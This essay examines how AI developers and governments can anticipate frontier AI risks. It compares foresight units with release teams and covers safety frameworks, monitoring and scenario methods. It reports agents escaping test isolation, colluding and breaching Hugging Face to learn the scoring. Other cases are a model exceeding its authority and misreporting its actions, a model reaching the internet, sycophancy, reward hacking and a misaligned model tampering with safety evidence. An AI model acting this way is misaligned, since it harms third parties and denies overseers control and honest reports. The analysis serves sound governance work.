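# How Governments and AI Developers Can Anticipate Frontier AI Risks Before Release Decisions

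## What is a foresight unit, and how does it differ from a release team?

A foresight unit is a small staff that studies possible future risks and choices and has no product to ship. Governments have had such units for decades, such as the US State Department's Policy Planning Staff. Some companies that build advanced AI now have them too. Anthropic has the Anthropic Institute, and OpenAI has a Strategic Futures team. Dean Ball, who heads the OpenAI team, described it in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World* as small and reporting to the company's Chief Strategy Officer.

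The same companies employ other people in release teams, whose work begins once a particular model exists. A release team tests the model, looks for ways to misuse it, and makes or advises on the decision to release it. Release teams and foresight units are easy to confuse because both worry about the same sorts of harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, but they differ mostly in timing. A release team asks whether a model is safe enough to release now, while a foresight unit asks what the company or government will wish, in one to three years, that it had started preparing today.

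### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, where "general-purpose" means that one model can write, program, analyse images and do many other things. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in nearly this sense. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) also covers specialised models, robots, and agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help), but it still defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power. The frontier moves as models improve, so this year's frontier model may be unremarkable in two years. A foresight unit spends much of its time on frontier models that nobody has built yet.

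A release decision is a developer's choice whether, when and with what safeguards to make a model available outside the company. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers tested new models, could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. Many developers tie such choices to a safety framework, a published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025.

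A forecast is a stated probability for an event that people can later check, such as a 30% chance that some model will break into a simulated company network without human help before the end of next year. A scenario is a detailed description of one possible future, which planners use to test their plans without claiming that it will happen. Bengio and colleagues include both: capability forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, and four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, which range from stagnation to a sharp acceleration. At most one of the four scenarios can come true, but the others will not count as errors because they were not predictions.

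### From the decision to train to public release

Bengio and colleagues divide the development of a general-purpose system into six stages: data collection, pre-training, post-training, system integration, deployment and release, and monitoring afterwards. A foresight unit has its best opportunity before the first stage, when the company decides whether to train a new model. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so executives who have paid for a model have strong reasons to use it. A release team has nothing to test at this point, but a foresight unit can ask what the planned model might be able to do and which safeguards would take longer to build than the model. A response's lead time is the time needed to put it in place after deciding on it. If a safeguard's lead time is longer than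 the time from the start of training to launch, the company has to start work on it before training begins.

In pre-training, developers train a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the base model by repeatedly showing it examples of the behaviour they want, rewarding good outputs and running tests.

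The release team usually starts work at this point, because there is now a model to examine. It runs evaluations, which are systematic tests of what the model can do, including dangerous things. It also organises red-teaming, in which people or automated systems deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Engineers then connect the model to filters, web access and other tools. Tools let the model do more, so the release team has to test the whole system too.

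Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public, according to Bengio and colleagues, and outsiders know little about how the companies use or safeguard them. A model may therefore be in use well before anyone decides whether to release it. A release team whose remit begins with the public launch doesn't cover this earlier use, but a foresight unit can at least point out the gap beforehand.

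The company then decides how to release the model. It can offer access through a website or programming interface and still tighten filters or cut off users later. Or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training, for anyone to download, but it cannot recall them afterwards. After either kind of release, staff watch for misuse and patch the problems they find. Before the company next decides whether to train a model, a foresight unit can compare what happened with what it had expected.

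No rule fixes this division of labour, and in a small company the same person may do both jobs.

### The two teams side by side

The table describes the typical case.

| | Release team | Foresight unit |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the work | A particular model that the company may release | A possible change in capabilities, uses or the outside world, whether or not a model exists |
| How far ahead it looks | Weeks or months, up to a launch and shortly after it | Months to years, across several models |
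| What evidence it has | Test results, red-team findings and early use of the model itself | Trends, past cases, expert judgement and forecasts, with no model to test |
| What it produces | An assessment of the model, required safeguards, advice to release, restrict or delay | Forecasts, scenarios, signs to watch for, proposals for safeguards and rules |
| What it can stop | A launch, if the leadership has given it that power | Often nothing: an advisory unit may recommend but cannot block or order |
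| How anyone could tell that it failed | The model does harm that testing should have caught, or its safeguards break soon after launch | A serious risk arrives that the unit never described, or its forecasts score badly over many questions |

The release team has better evidence than the foresight unit, but that evidence is weaker than it looks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap," meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how a system will behave in use. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous capability. The team also works to a deadline, and a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival.

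A foresight unit doesn't work to a launch date, but a unit inside a company still depends on that company's revenue for its salaries. A foresight unit also has less evidence than a release team at every point. If it gives a warning, the company acts on it, and the harm never comes, it is hard to tell whether the warning was good or a false alarm. A release team that blocks a model faces some of the same doubt, but it has test results to show.

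A safety framework needs both kinds of work. The World Internet Conference recommends that, where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers set capability thresholds in advance and test against them before deployment. A release team can apply a threshold in the week before a launch, but someone must have chosen it earlier and started building the safeguard it requires.

### The Collingridge dilemma

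The difficulty of acting early is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave it its standard form in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote (quoted by the technology critic Evgeny Morozov in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. Collingridge called this the "dilemma of control" (*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018), and others now call it the Collingridge dilemma.

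His example was the car. In 1908 manufacturers and lawmakers could easily have altered its design and use, but nobody could predict social effects such as air pollution, which would appear only once millions of people drove. By the time those effects were visible, whole industries and ways of living depended on the car as it was.

Some technologies have been controlled successfully, which the argument, taken literally, rules out. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, treats the dilemma as a tension between two conditions that vary from case to case. These are knowledge of the risk and its causes, and control, meaning the technical, legal and political capacity to intervene.

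Industrial democracies have done well where one of the two was favourable. A new factory process may be unfamiliar, but its pollutants follow known chemistry, so regulators can work out what to limit. Civil aviation is complex and its disasters are too rare to study easily, but a limited number of competent organisations run standardised equipment with layers of backup. The article's hard cases are risks with newly identified causes, risks that depend heavily on how people and governments respond, and technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined.

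Frontier AI looks a lot like the last of these, though some of its risks are easier to anticipate than others. If a model helps someone produce a known pathogen, the route to the harm is new, but biologists already understand the pathogen, so a foresight unit can start from what they know. It has far less to start from when the harm would come from many AI agents interacting, or from millions of people changing their habits.

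The dilemma also arises in the development of a single model. Before training, a company can change its plans cheaply but knows little about what the model will do. Just before release, it knows much more, but it has already spent the money, and its staff, investors and customers are waiting. Foresight units work near the start of this process and release teams near the end.

### The evidence dilemma

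Even with Collingridge's problem, a technology's harms can sometimes be fixed after it has spread. Countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards, and the UCLA article counts that as a success, provided that the environment can tolerate the delay. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper from April 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues consider harms for which a later fix would not be good enough. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that matches or exceeds the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

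For most risks they favour a strategy they call "observe and mitigate", in which a company releases a technology in stages, watches for harm, and aims its stricter measures at the problems that turn up. This is reasonable, because safeguards and regulations that come too soon can be expensive and protect nobody. But the strategy fails for what they call severe harm, an incident bad enough to significantly harm humanity, because waiting to observe the first case would mean letting that harm happen. They cite the Manhattan Project as a precedent. Its scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by theory before any test.

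Developers face an evidence dilemma because they must research and prepare mitigations for severe harms before they have clear evidence of the capabilities behind them. This work may well be wasted, since the safeguard can turn out to be infeasible, disproportionate or unnecessary. The term comes from the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues apply it to policymakers, who may entrench ineffective rules if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait.

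Shah and colleagues respond by sorting risks into two groups. They work now on risks where they can foresee how the necessary capability might arise, and defer the rest until there is more evidence. The first group includes misuse by hostile users and misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Most of the risks that might follow from superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, fall in the second group.

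This is a sensible way to ration effort, but it depends on the paper's stated assumption of "approximate continuity". Under this assumption, large jumps in capability should require comparable increases in computing power and research effort, so a deferred risk should become visible before it arrives. Progress could still be fast in calendar time. If AI systems begin to automate AI research, the authors warn, there may be very little time to notice a problem and react.

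A safeguard can take longer to build than a dangerous capability takes to develop. Suppose a capability takes six months to go from its first clear signs to the threshold that matters, and the safeguard against it takes twelve months to build. A company that waits for the signs will spend six months unprotected, even if the capability grows smoothly. Shah and colleagues therefore want developers to time their preparations by forecasts of when a model will reach a threshold. Putting off a problem also creates monitoring work. Shah and colleagues defer the problem of "goal drift", in which a model's aims change as it reasons and learns during use, but add that somebody must keep monitoring how well models learn during use. A release team busy with this month's model is poorly placed to do that.

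### Two questions

A separate unit can do this work only if it learns enough about future risks, early enough, to justify starting one costly safeguard before another. A list of everything that might go wrong is easy to write but does not help anyone decide which safeguard to start first.

The second question is whether anyone acts on the unit's warnings. Experience outside AI gives reason for doubt. Governments once hoped that formal technology assessments and environmental impact assessments would guide decisions in advance. *Social Control of Technological Risks* concludes that they rarely did, and that many turned to easier questions or were reduced to paperwork. The article also cites work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries and other natural resources, in which political pressure pushes officials to settle uncertain estimates on the optimistic side so that harvesting can continue.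 A developer with a finished model and an uncertain warning is under similar pressure, and could release the model on schedule even if the unit identified the risk correctly and reported it in time.

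## Which risks appear before a release decision, or outside it?

Safety frameworks guard against this pressure by setting conditions for a release before anyone has a finished model to sell. A release gate is the point where a developer checks a model against those conditions. It has four parts: a capability threshold, a test of whether the model has reached it, a safeguard required at that threshold, and a person who signs off on the release.

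### How a release gate works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. A Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards. It can recommend approval, further testing or stronger protections, but the company's leadership decides.

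One threshold in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's safeguards at this level include filters on dangerous requests, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model's weights. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead.

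The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a defined package of safeguards, called ASL-3, for a model that crossed a threshold. The current policy, which also drops an earlier pledge to pause, instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is low. Anthropic's reason is that it cannot yet say in detail which tests or safeguards future models will need. That is candid, but the new approach leaves more to the judgement of whoever signs off.

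Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3, September 2025) sets "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests to show when a model is getting close to one. If a model reaches a level, staff write a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate before an external launch. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

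All these gates have a real model to test, a launch date that forces a decision, and signatories who can delay the launch.

### A gate that held: GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform and did not always report its actions accurately, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which The Free Press Journal could not identify in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

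The trouble came partly from an improvement in the new model, which was less "lazy", meaning less likely to slacken when a task became difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done.

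The news came out a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, a bad time to have no new model, so the company was under some commercial pressure when it held the model back. The decision would be more impressive if OpenAI had had nothing else to offer, but it could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun to release only weeks before.

Jain's reasons also concerned the model's conduct, not a new level of dangerous capability, so a gate that tested only for capability thresholds could have let the model through. Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high standard for models it releases to users. By September the company had already trained GPT-6.1 Astra and run it in tests. The gate protected ChatGPT's users, but it came too late to prevent any harm the model might have done during training and testing.

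### Harm during training, testing and internal use

Such harm had already happened between 11 and 13 July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test was scored.

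The attack took place during an evaluation, before any release decision. OpenAI had foreseen that models might misbehave inside the company and already monitored some of them. But it had concentrated on internal deployments and large runs of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from rewards for successful outputs. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, explains that the company considered those the riskiest work. OpenAI's monitoring did not cover some other runs in which a model could use tools.

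OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI was testing its own system on an incident it already understood, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would handle a new kind of attack. But it does suggest that wider use of monitoring, which OpenAI already had, could have given staff more than a day to intervene.

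The framework did not help either, because its rule on safeguards during development applies at the Critical level and OpenAI had not yet placed any model there. OpenAI did not determine until 7 August that the upcoming GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities.

After the attack, OpenAI paused all work in its research clusters that let a frontier model run code or use tools with internet access, then restored it piece by piece under stricter isolation. It stopped RL training for two weeks on the models it meant to release and held back its largest planned run. It also extended monitoring to all RL training and tool-using evaluations of its more capable models. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. Otherwise, they should pause the activity.

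A separate failure occurred in internal deployment, after OpenAI gave some staff limited access to a model built for long-running tasks. On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that the model had failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI knew that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions, but it did not have tests for these particular failures. It paused access, used the failures to write new tests, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited use.

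OpenAI sees this as a reason to release models in stages, and I think it is partly right, because a few employees found the problem before millions of customers could. But internal deployment is a safe way to find problems only if the model cannot do much damage there. Employees may give a model access to the live internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the safety policy that OpenAI published in November 2026. In some respects the model then has more access than it would as a product.

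Anthropic's policy also describes how a misaligned model in wide use inside an AI company could manipulate the training of the next model and tamper with the evidence staff use to judge whether that next model is safe. A later release decision would then rely on corrupted test results.

The changes OpenAI made in August did not prevent another failure. On 20 September a research model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been offline. Monitoring caught it within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint. Detection had improved since July, and stopping the model was now the slow step. If this alert belonged to the highest-priority class, the delay far exceeded the 30 minutes OpenAI had set a month earlier. The company then halted training and evaluation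 of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports, and built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command.

### Harm that builds up across releases and companies

A release gate covers one model from one company, and some harms are too small to see at that scale. Suppose a developer accepts any model that is no more than 5% worse than its predecessor on some measure of manipulation. Ten releases later, its model could be 63% worse than the first, even though each one passed.

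Manipulation is an example of a harm that a developer removed from its release criteria. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in its framework. A fair argument for the change is that a threshold needs a test, and nobody can measure a shift in public opinion in a laboratory the week before a launch. But if developers don't test for manipulation before release, somebody else has to watch for it. Harmful manipulation has since reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document that explains how the company meets new legal requirements.

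Anthropic also cannot rely on a test of one model to judge whether its threshold for automated research has been crossed. One of the two ways to cross it is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from AI doing the research. Staff have to compare the new pace with the fastest earlier progress over at least three generations of models, so someone has to maintain a time series between launches.

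The problem is harder when several companies contribute. If five developers offer models that help equally with the same crime, each can correctly say that withdrawing its own model would change little, because criminals could use the other four. Anthropic allows this kind of argument, which it calls "marginal risk analysis", but sets conditions. When the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors, must approve the risk assessment. If Anthropic judges that the risk from the whole industry is high, it must also publish what it knows about its competitors' capabilities and safeguards.

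Under OpenAI's framework, the company may "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). Companies can defend each such adjustment as a response to their rivals, so the standard can fall across the industry even if no single release check fails.

### Safeguards that take longer than a release cycle

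OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 in October. Few serious safeguards can be put in place within a month, so a company that discovers it needs one at the release decision must delay the model or release it with a weaker safeguard.

Anthropic started work on its ASL-3 protections early. In October 2024 the company said its teams were already building safeguards for models more dangerous than any it then had (Anthropic, 2026). These included several layers of filters, monitoring after the fact and dozens of security measures. The company switched the protections on in May 2025, so they took at least seven months to put in place. Under its May 2025 policy, if a model needed the protections before they were ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk" by other means.

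Protection against state hackers will probably take much longer. Anthropic's policy recommends security roughly at SL4 for its most demanding thresholds. SL4 is a level defined by the research institute RAND, and it should withstand most ordinary operations by the world's leading state hackers. Anthropic has started "moonshot" research projects on security against such attackers, and says that some of the methods may be unconventional. It plans this work in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, and grades its own progress on them. The goals are not binding, though the company says it will try not to weaken them just because it has missed them.

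OpenAI, by contrast, had to rebuild much of its research infrastructure while working on GPT-6 Astra. By its own account, this brought "great cost and delays", and in mid-August many of the model's training and testing jobs still had to be moved to the new systems. Rebuilding a year earlier would also have cost money, but it would have interrupted fewer projects.

### Evidence of schedule pressure

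Release reviews can also miss the risks they are meant to catch. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, so it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI said the following month that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but automated tests and user trials had looked good, and the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It began to withdraw the update three days after launch and later called the launch the wrong decision.

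OpenAI says it overruled its testers because their doubts were subjective and the numbers were favourable. A longer schedule would have helped only if someone had used the time to turn those doubts into a test, so OpenAI's account doesn't quite support the common view that this case proves haste.

A *Financial Times* report from the same month offers more direct evidence of haste. People familiar with OpenAI's testing told the newspaper that staff and outside groups now had days for evaluations that had once taken months. OpenAI replied that it had made the process more efficient, partly through automation, and that it was confident in its tests for catastrophic risks. Both accounts may be true, since automated tests are faster but find only the problems they are written to find.

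Anthropic has admitted to a milder version of the problem. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, the company found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The longer interval probably improved each evaluation, but it also meant that a model could change for longer before the next one.

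In November 2026 the state of California sued OpenAI. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged about 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI did pause its training twice in 2026 and shelve a model it could have sold. But it made all three decisions after something had visibly gone wrong in tests or training, so they don't show how the company responds to a warning when no incident has occurred.

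### Moving the checks earlier

Developers have started to add checks before the release decision. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI aspires for this documentation to amount to a full safety case, but doubts that anyone can yet make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

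This would have covered the September incident, which happened in training. The July attack happened in an evaluation, so a gate that covered only training runs would have missed it. OpenAI has also signed agreements with outside assessors who will examine its models during training and internal use.

In December, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies should have to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The limit would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

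Anthropic does some of its risk checks on a regular schedule, separate from releases. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models and on any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models already covered. If it identifies such an internal model between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. In each report, it must state the risk that remains after safeguards and review earlier decisions to deploy models internally. A regular schedule suits harms that build up slowly, because Anthropic has to assess all the models together even in a quarter without a major launch.

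The 30 days start when Anthropic determines that the model is riskier, and by then the model is already in use. So the rule makes internal deployment more transparent but doesn't require any check before it begins. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, welcomes the reports but says they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. The policy requires outside review only when a report on a model past the automated-research threshold omits important information from its public version, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review.

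California law has moved in the same direction. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also send summaries of their assessments of that risk to the state, by default every three months. But the statute defines a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars in property losses. It therefore does not cover harm that accumulates over years of ordinary use.

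Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories assess risks throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market, and go ahead with development or use only if they find the risks acceptable. The Act applies mainly to models on the European market, so it places weaker constraints on a model that never leaves the company.

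### What earlier checks leave undone

These measures could close much of the gap in training, testing and internal use without a foresight unit. OpenAI took about five weeks after the Hugging Face attack to extend its monitoring and start imposing stricter isolation. Ordinary security and safety staff can do that work, and a gate before each run would give them the authority to insist on it.

Testing at an earlier gate still covers only the hazards that someone has thought of. OpenAI's evaluations missed the failures it disclosed on 20 July because nobody had written tests for them, and a safety case would have missed them for the same reason. Someone has to ask what the next model might do that the current one cannot, and a release team preparing a launch has little time for that.

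Earlier gates do even less about harm spread across an industry, since each company still approves only its own models. They also do little about safeguards that take a long time to develop. A gate before training might reveal the need for one a few months sooner, which doesn't help much if the work takes two years. Anthropic's roadmap addresses such work, and the policy behind it does not call for a separate foresight unit. The case for a unit is therefore narrow despite the many gaps, and depends on whether dedicated staff would choose the long projects better, or start them sooner, than safety teams who plan them alongside other duties.

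They would also have to persuade someone to pay. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. If a foresight unit had recommended this monitoring in June 2026, OpenAI's leaders would have had to accept that cost before any of the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

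## How can a small unit reason about risks that have not yet appeared?

To justify that cost in June, a foresight unit would have needed an argument that didn't rest on an incident. Strategic foresight is a set of methods for building such arguments. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the UK's Government Office for Science, contrasts foresight with forecasting models, which extend past trends on the assumption that the system behind them stays the same. Foresight allows for the system to change, so planners consider several possible futures and ask which of their plans would work in each.

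Governments developed these methods for subjects that change more slowly than AI. GO-Science advises setting scenarios at least five years ahead, and generally ten to twenty. A unit at an AI developer looks one to three years ahead and may have to redo its scenarios whenever a new model appears.

The steps are easier to follow with a single risk. In this hypothetical example, an AI developer's foresight unit worries in January 2026 about agents acting outside their assigned task during internal testing. Real agents did this at Hugging Face that July, so the example benefits from hindsight. It illustrates the method but is not evidence that a real unit would have foreseen the attack.

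### Scanning and sorting

Horizon scanning is the systematic collection of early signs of change, including "weak signals" that are too faint or ambiguous to prove anything alone. GO-Science suggests that two or three people organise the work and recruit up to ten scanners from different backgrounds. Each scanner writes about one page a week on a new development and why it might matter, so ten people produce about 60 pages in six weeks. The group then places the findings on a grid of likelihood and impact and picks four to eight for a report. A unit short of time can start from a published list, such as the 25 possible disruptions in the OECD's *Strategic Foresight Toolkit for Resilient Public Policy*, though these lists go out of date quickly.

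One weak signal came from METR (2026), which removed or rewrote some of its test tasks that January, partly because models could easily "reward-hack" them, meaning score well without doing the task as intended. Someone scanning for new risks might have asked what happens when the easiest way to score well is to leave the test environment, though most readers would have seen the changes as routine maintenance.

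The unit next sorts its findings by importance and certainty. Important and nearly certain changes call for action now, and important but uncertain ones go into scenarios. The unit monitors uncertain changes that seem unimportant and drops the rest. At the imagined developer, staff are nearly certain that agents will take on longer tasks and that the company will run more tests with tools. They don't know how fast capabilities will grow, or whether more capable agents will follow instructions better or worse.

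### Contrasting scenarios

In GO-Science's basic method, the unit combines two important, independent uncertainties to produce four scenarios. Here they are the pace of progress (slow or fast) and whether agents keep to their tasks. The unit writes a page or two on each scenario, including details such as how many tests run at once and who reads the records.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett, 2025) describes four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI. In this research agenda, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, rates each scenario for four kinds of risk. One is "lock-in", a harmful political order that nobody can later undo.

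| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies continue with little government intervention | High | High | Medium | Medium |
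| Threat of Sabotage | Countries slow one another's projects by threatening to sabotage them | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the team's own judgements. The team openly favours the first scenario and calls the other three "reckless and dangerous". GO-Science warns against scenarios that are wholly attractive or wholly grim, and a government that favours a national project would probably not accept this set as a fair test of its plans. The scenarios are more useful for sorting research questions. The agenda lists about 400 questions and shows which scenarios the most important ones matter in. Trends in the computing power that frontier models need matter in all four, so a unit could study these trends without first deciding which future is most likely.

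AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes a path towards very powerful AI, with dates for events along the way. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued in November 2026 that AI performance on real research tasks inside OpenAI had grown far more slowly from June to October than the scenario projected. Dates let readers check a scenario in this way. But a planner who tests a plan against only one scenario learns how it would do in only one future.

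### Stress tests and the search for robust actions

The unit now tests present plans against each scenario. GO-Science assigns a group to each one and asks whether a plan is robust (it works as it stands), needs modification, or is redundant. Groups may not change the scenario to rescue a favourite plan. The imagined developer's results might look like this:

| Plan | Slow, agents keep to tasks | Slow, agents stray | Fast, agents keep to tasks | Fast, agents stray |
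|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff read a sample of test records afterwards | Robust | Modify | Modify | Redundant |
| Software monitors every test that uses tools | Modify | Robust | Modify | Robust |
| Tests have no internet access unless someone approves an exception | Robust | Robust | Robust | Robust |

Cutting off internet access helps in every scenario because it also guards against outside hackers and careless configuration. That makes it a good first safeguard, since the company can adopt it without agreeing on which scenario to expect.

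However, an action that is useful in every scenario can still be too weak for the worst one. An agent that is good at hacking may find a hole in the isolation, so the unit also needs monitoring, which is fully worth the effort only if agents stray. To justify monitoring, the unit has to say how likely straying is and how bad it would be. *Foresight for AGI Safety Strategy*, a blog post by a safety researcher with government experience, recommends robust plans but also accepts that planners must eventually rank scenarios by plausibility.

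### Backcasting

Backcasting means starting from an outcome and working back through the steps that would lead to it. GO-Science starts from a preferred future, places the necessary events on a timeline, and marks each as wholly, partly or not at all within the planners' control.

Suppose the imagined developer wants to be able, by December, to stop any straying agent within five minutes. Someone must have the authority to stop a test without asking a director. That person needs an alarm, the alarm needs software that watches every test, and the software needs a complete list of tests. In January the company has no such list, so its first job is to compile one, which is dull work but costs almost nothing.

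The unit can also work back from a possible harm to its causes. For example, an agent needs a route to the internet to break into another company. It might have one because somebody set up a test in a hurry and nobody was responsible for checking it.

MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* applies similar reasoning to the whole world in its first scenario. The team starts from a global halt and works out what has to exist beforehand, including ways to monitor computing power, emergency plans and a detailed design for the "off switch". The team admits that plans for the switch still lack a concrete goal.

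Backcasting can make one route look inevitable. GO-Science describes an exercise of about 90 minutes that partly corrects this. One group works forwards from the present while another works backwards from the outcome, and neither sees the other's timeline until both have finished.

### Indicators and triggers

A good indicator takes different values in different scenarios. For example, an agent's attempts to reach systems outside its assigned task can show whether it strays, but task length cannot, because agents complete longer tasks in both of the fast scenarios.

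OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports one indicator, the estimated share of research tasks taking a human two to four hours that agents complete on their own. It rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% in writing code for the systems that serve models to users, so a unit worried about one kind of work should track that kind separately. Indicators that are easy to collect can also mislead. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

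Staff need to check many tests to find rare events. If agents misbehave in one test out of 1,000 on average, staff who check 1,000 tests have a 37% chance of finding nothing. They would have to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. A weekly report of no cases is therefore hard to interpret unless it also gives the number of tests staff checked.

A trigger set too low produces false alarms, so people learn to ignore it, while one set too high leaves no time to respond. The unit can attach a minor, reversible response to a low trigger and save more disruptive measures for a higher one. Managers should agree on both triggers and their responses before the indicator moves, because afterwards the people whose projects would stop have a reason to dispute the reading.

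Marie Davidsen Buhl of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, considered a project to monitor for AI crises but preferred other work because the warning signs seemed hard to specify. That objection is serious for a crisis that could begin anywhere in the world, but weaker inside a company that holds the records of its own tests.

### The lead-time rule

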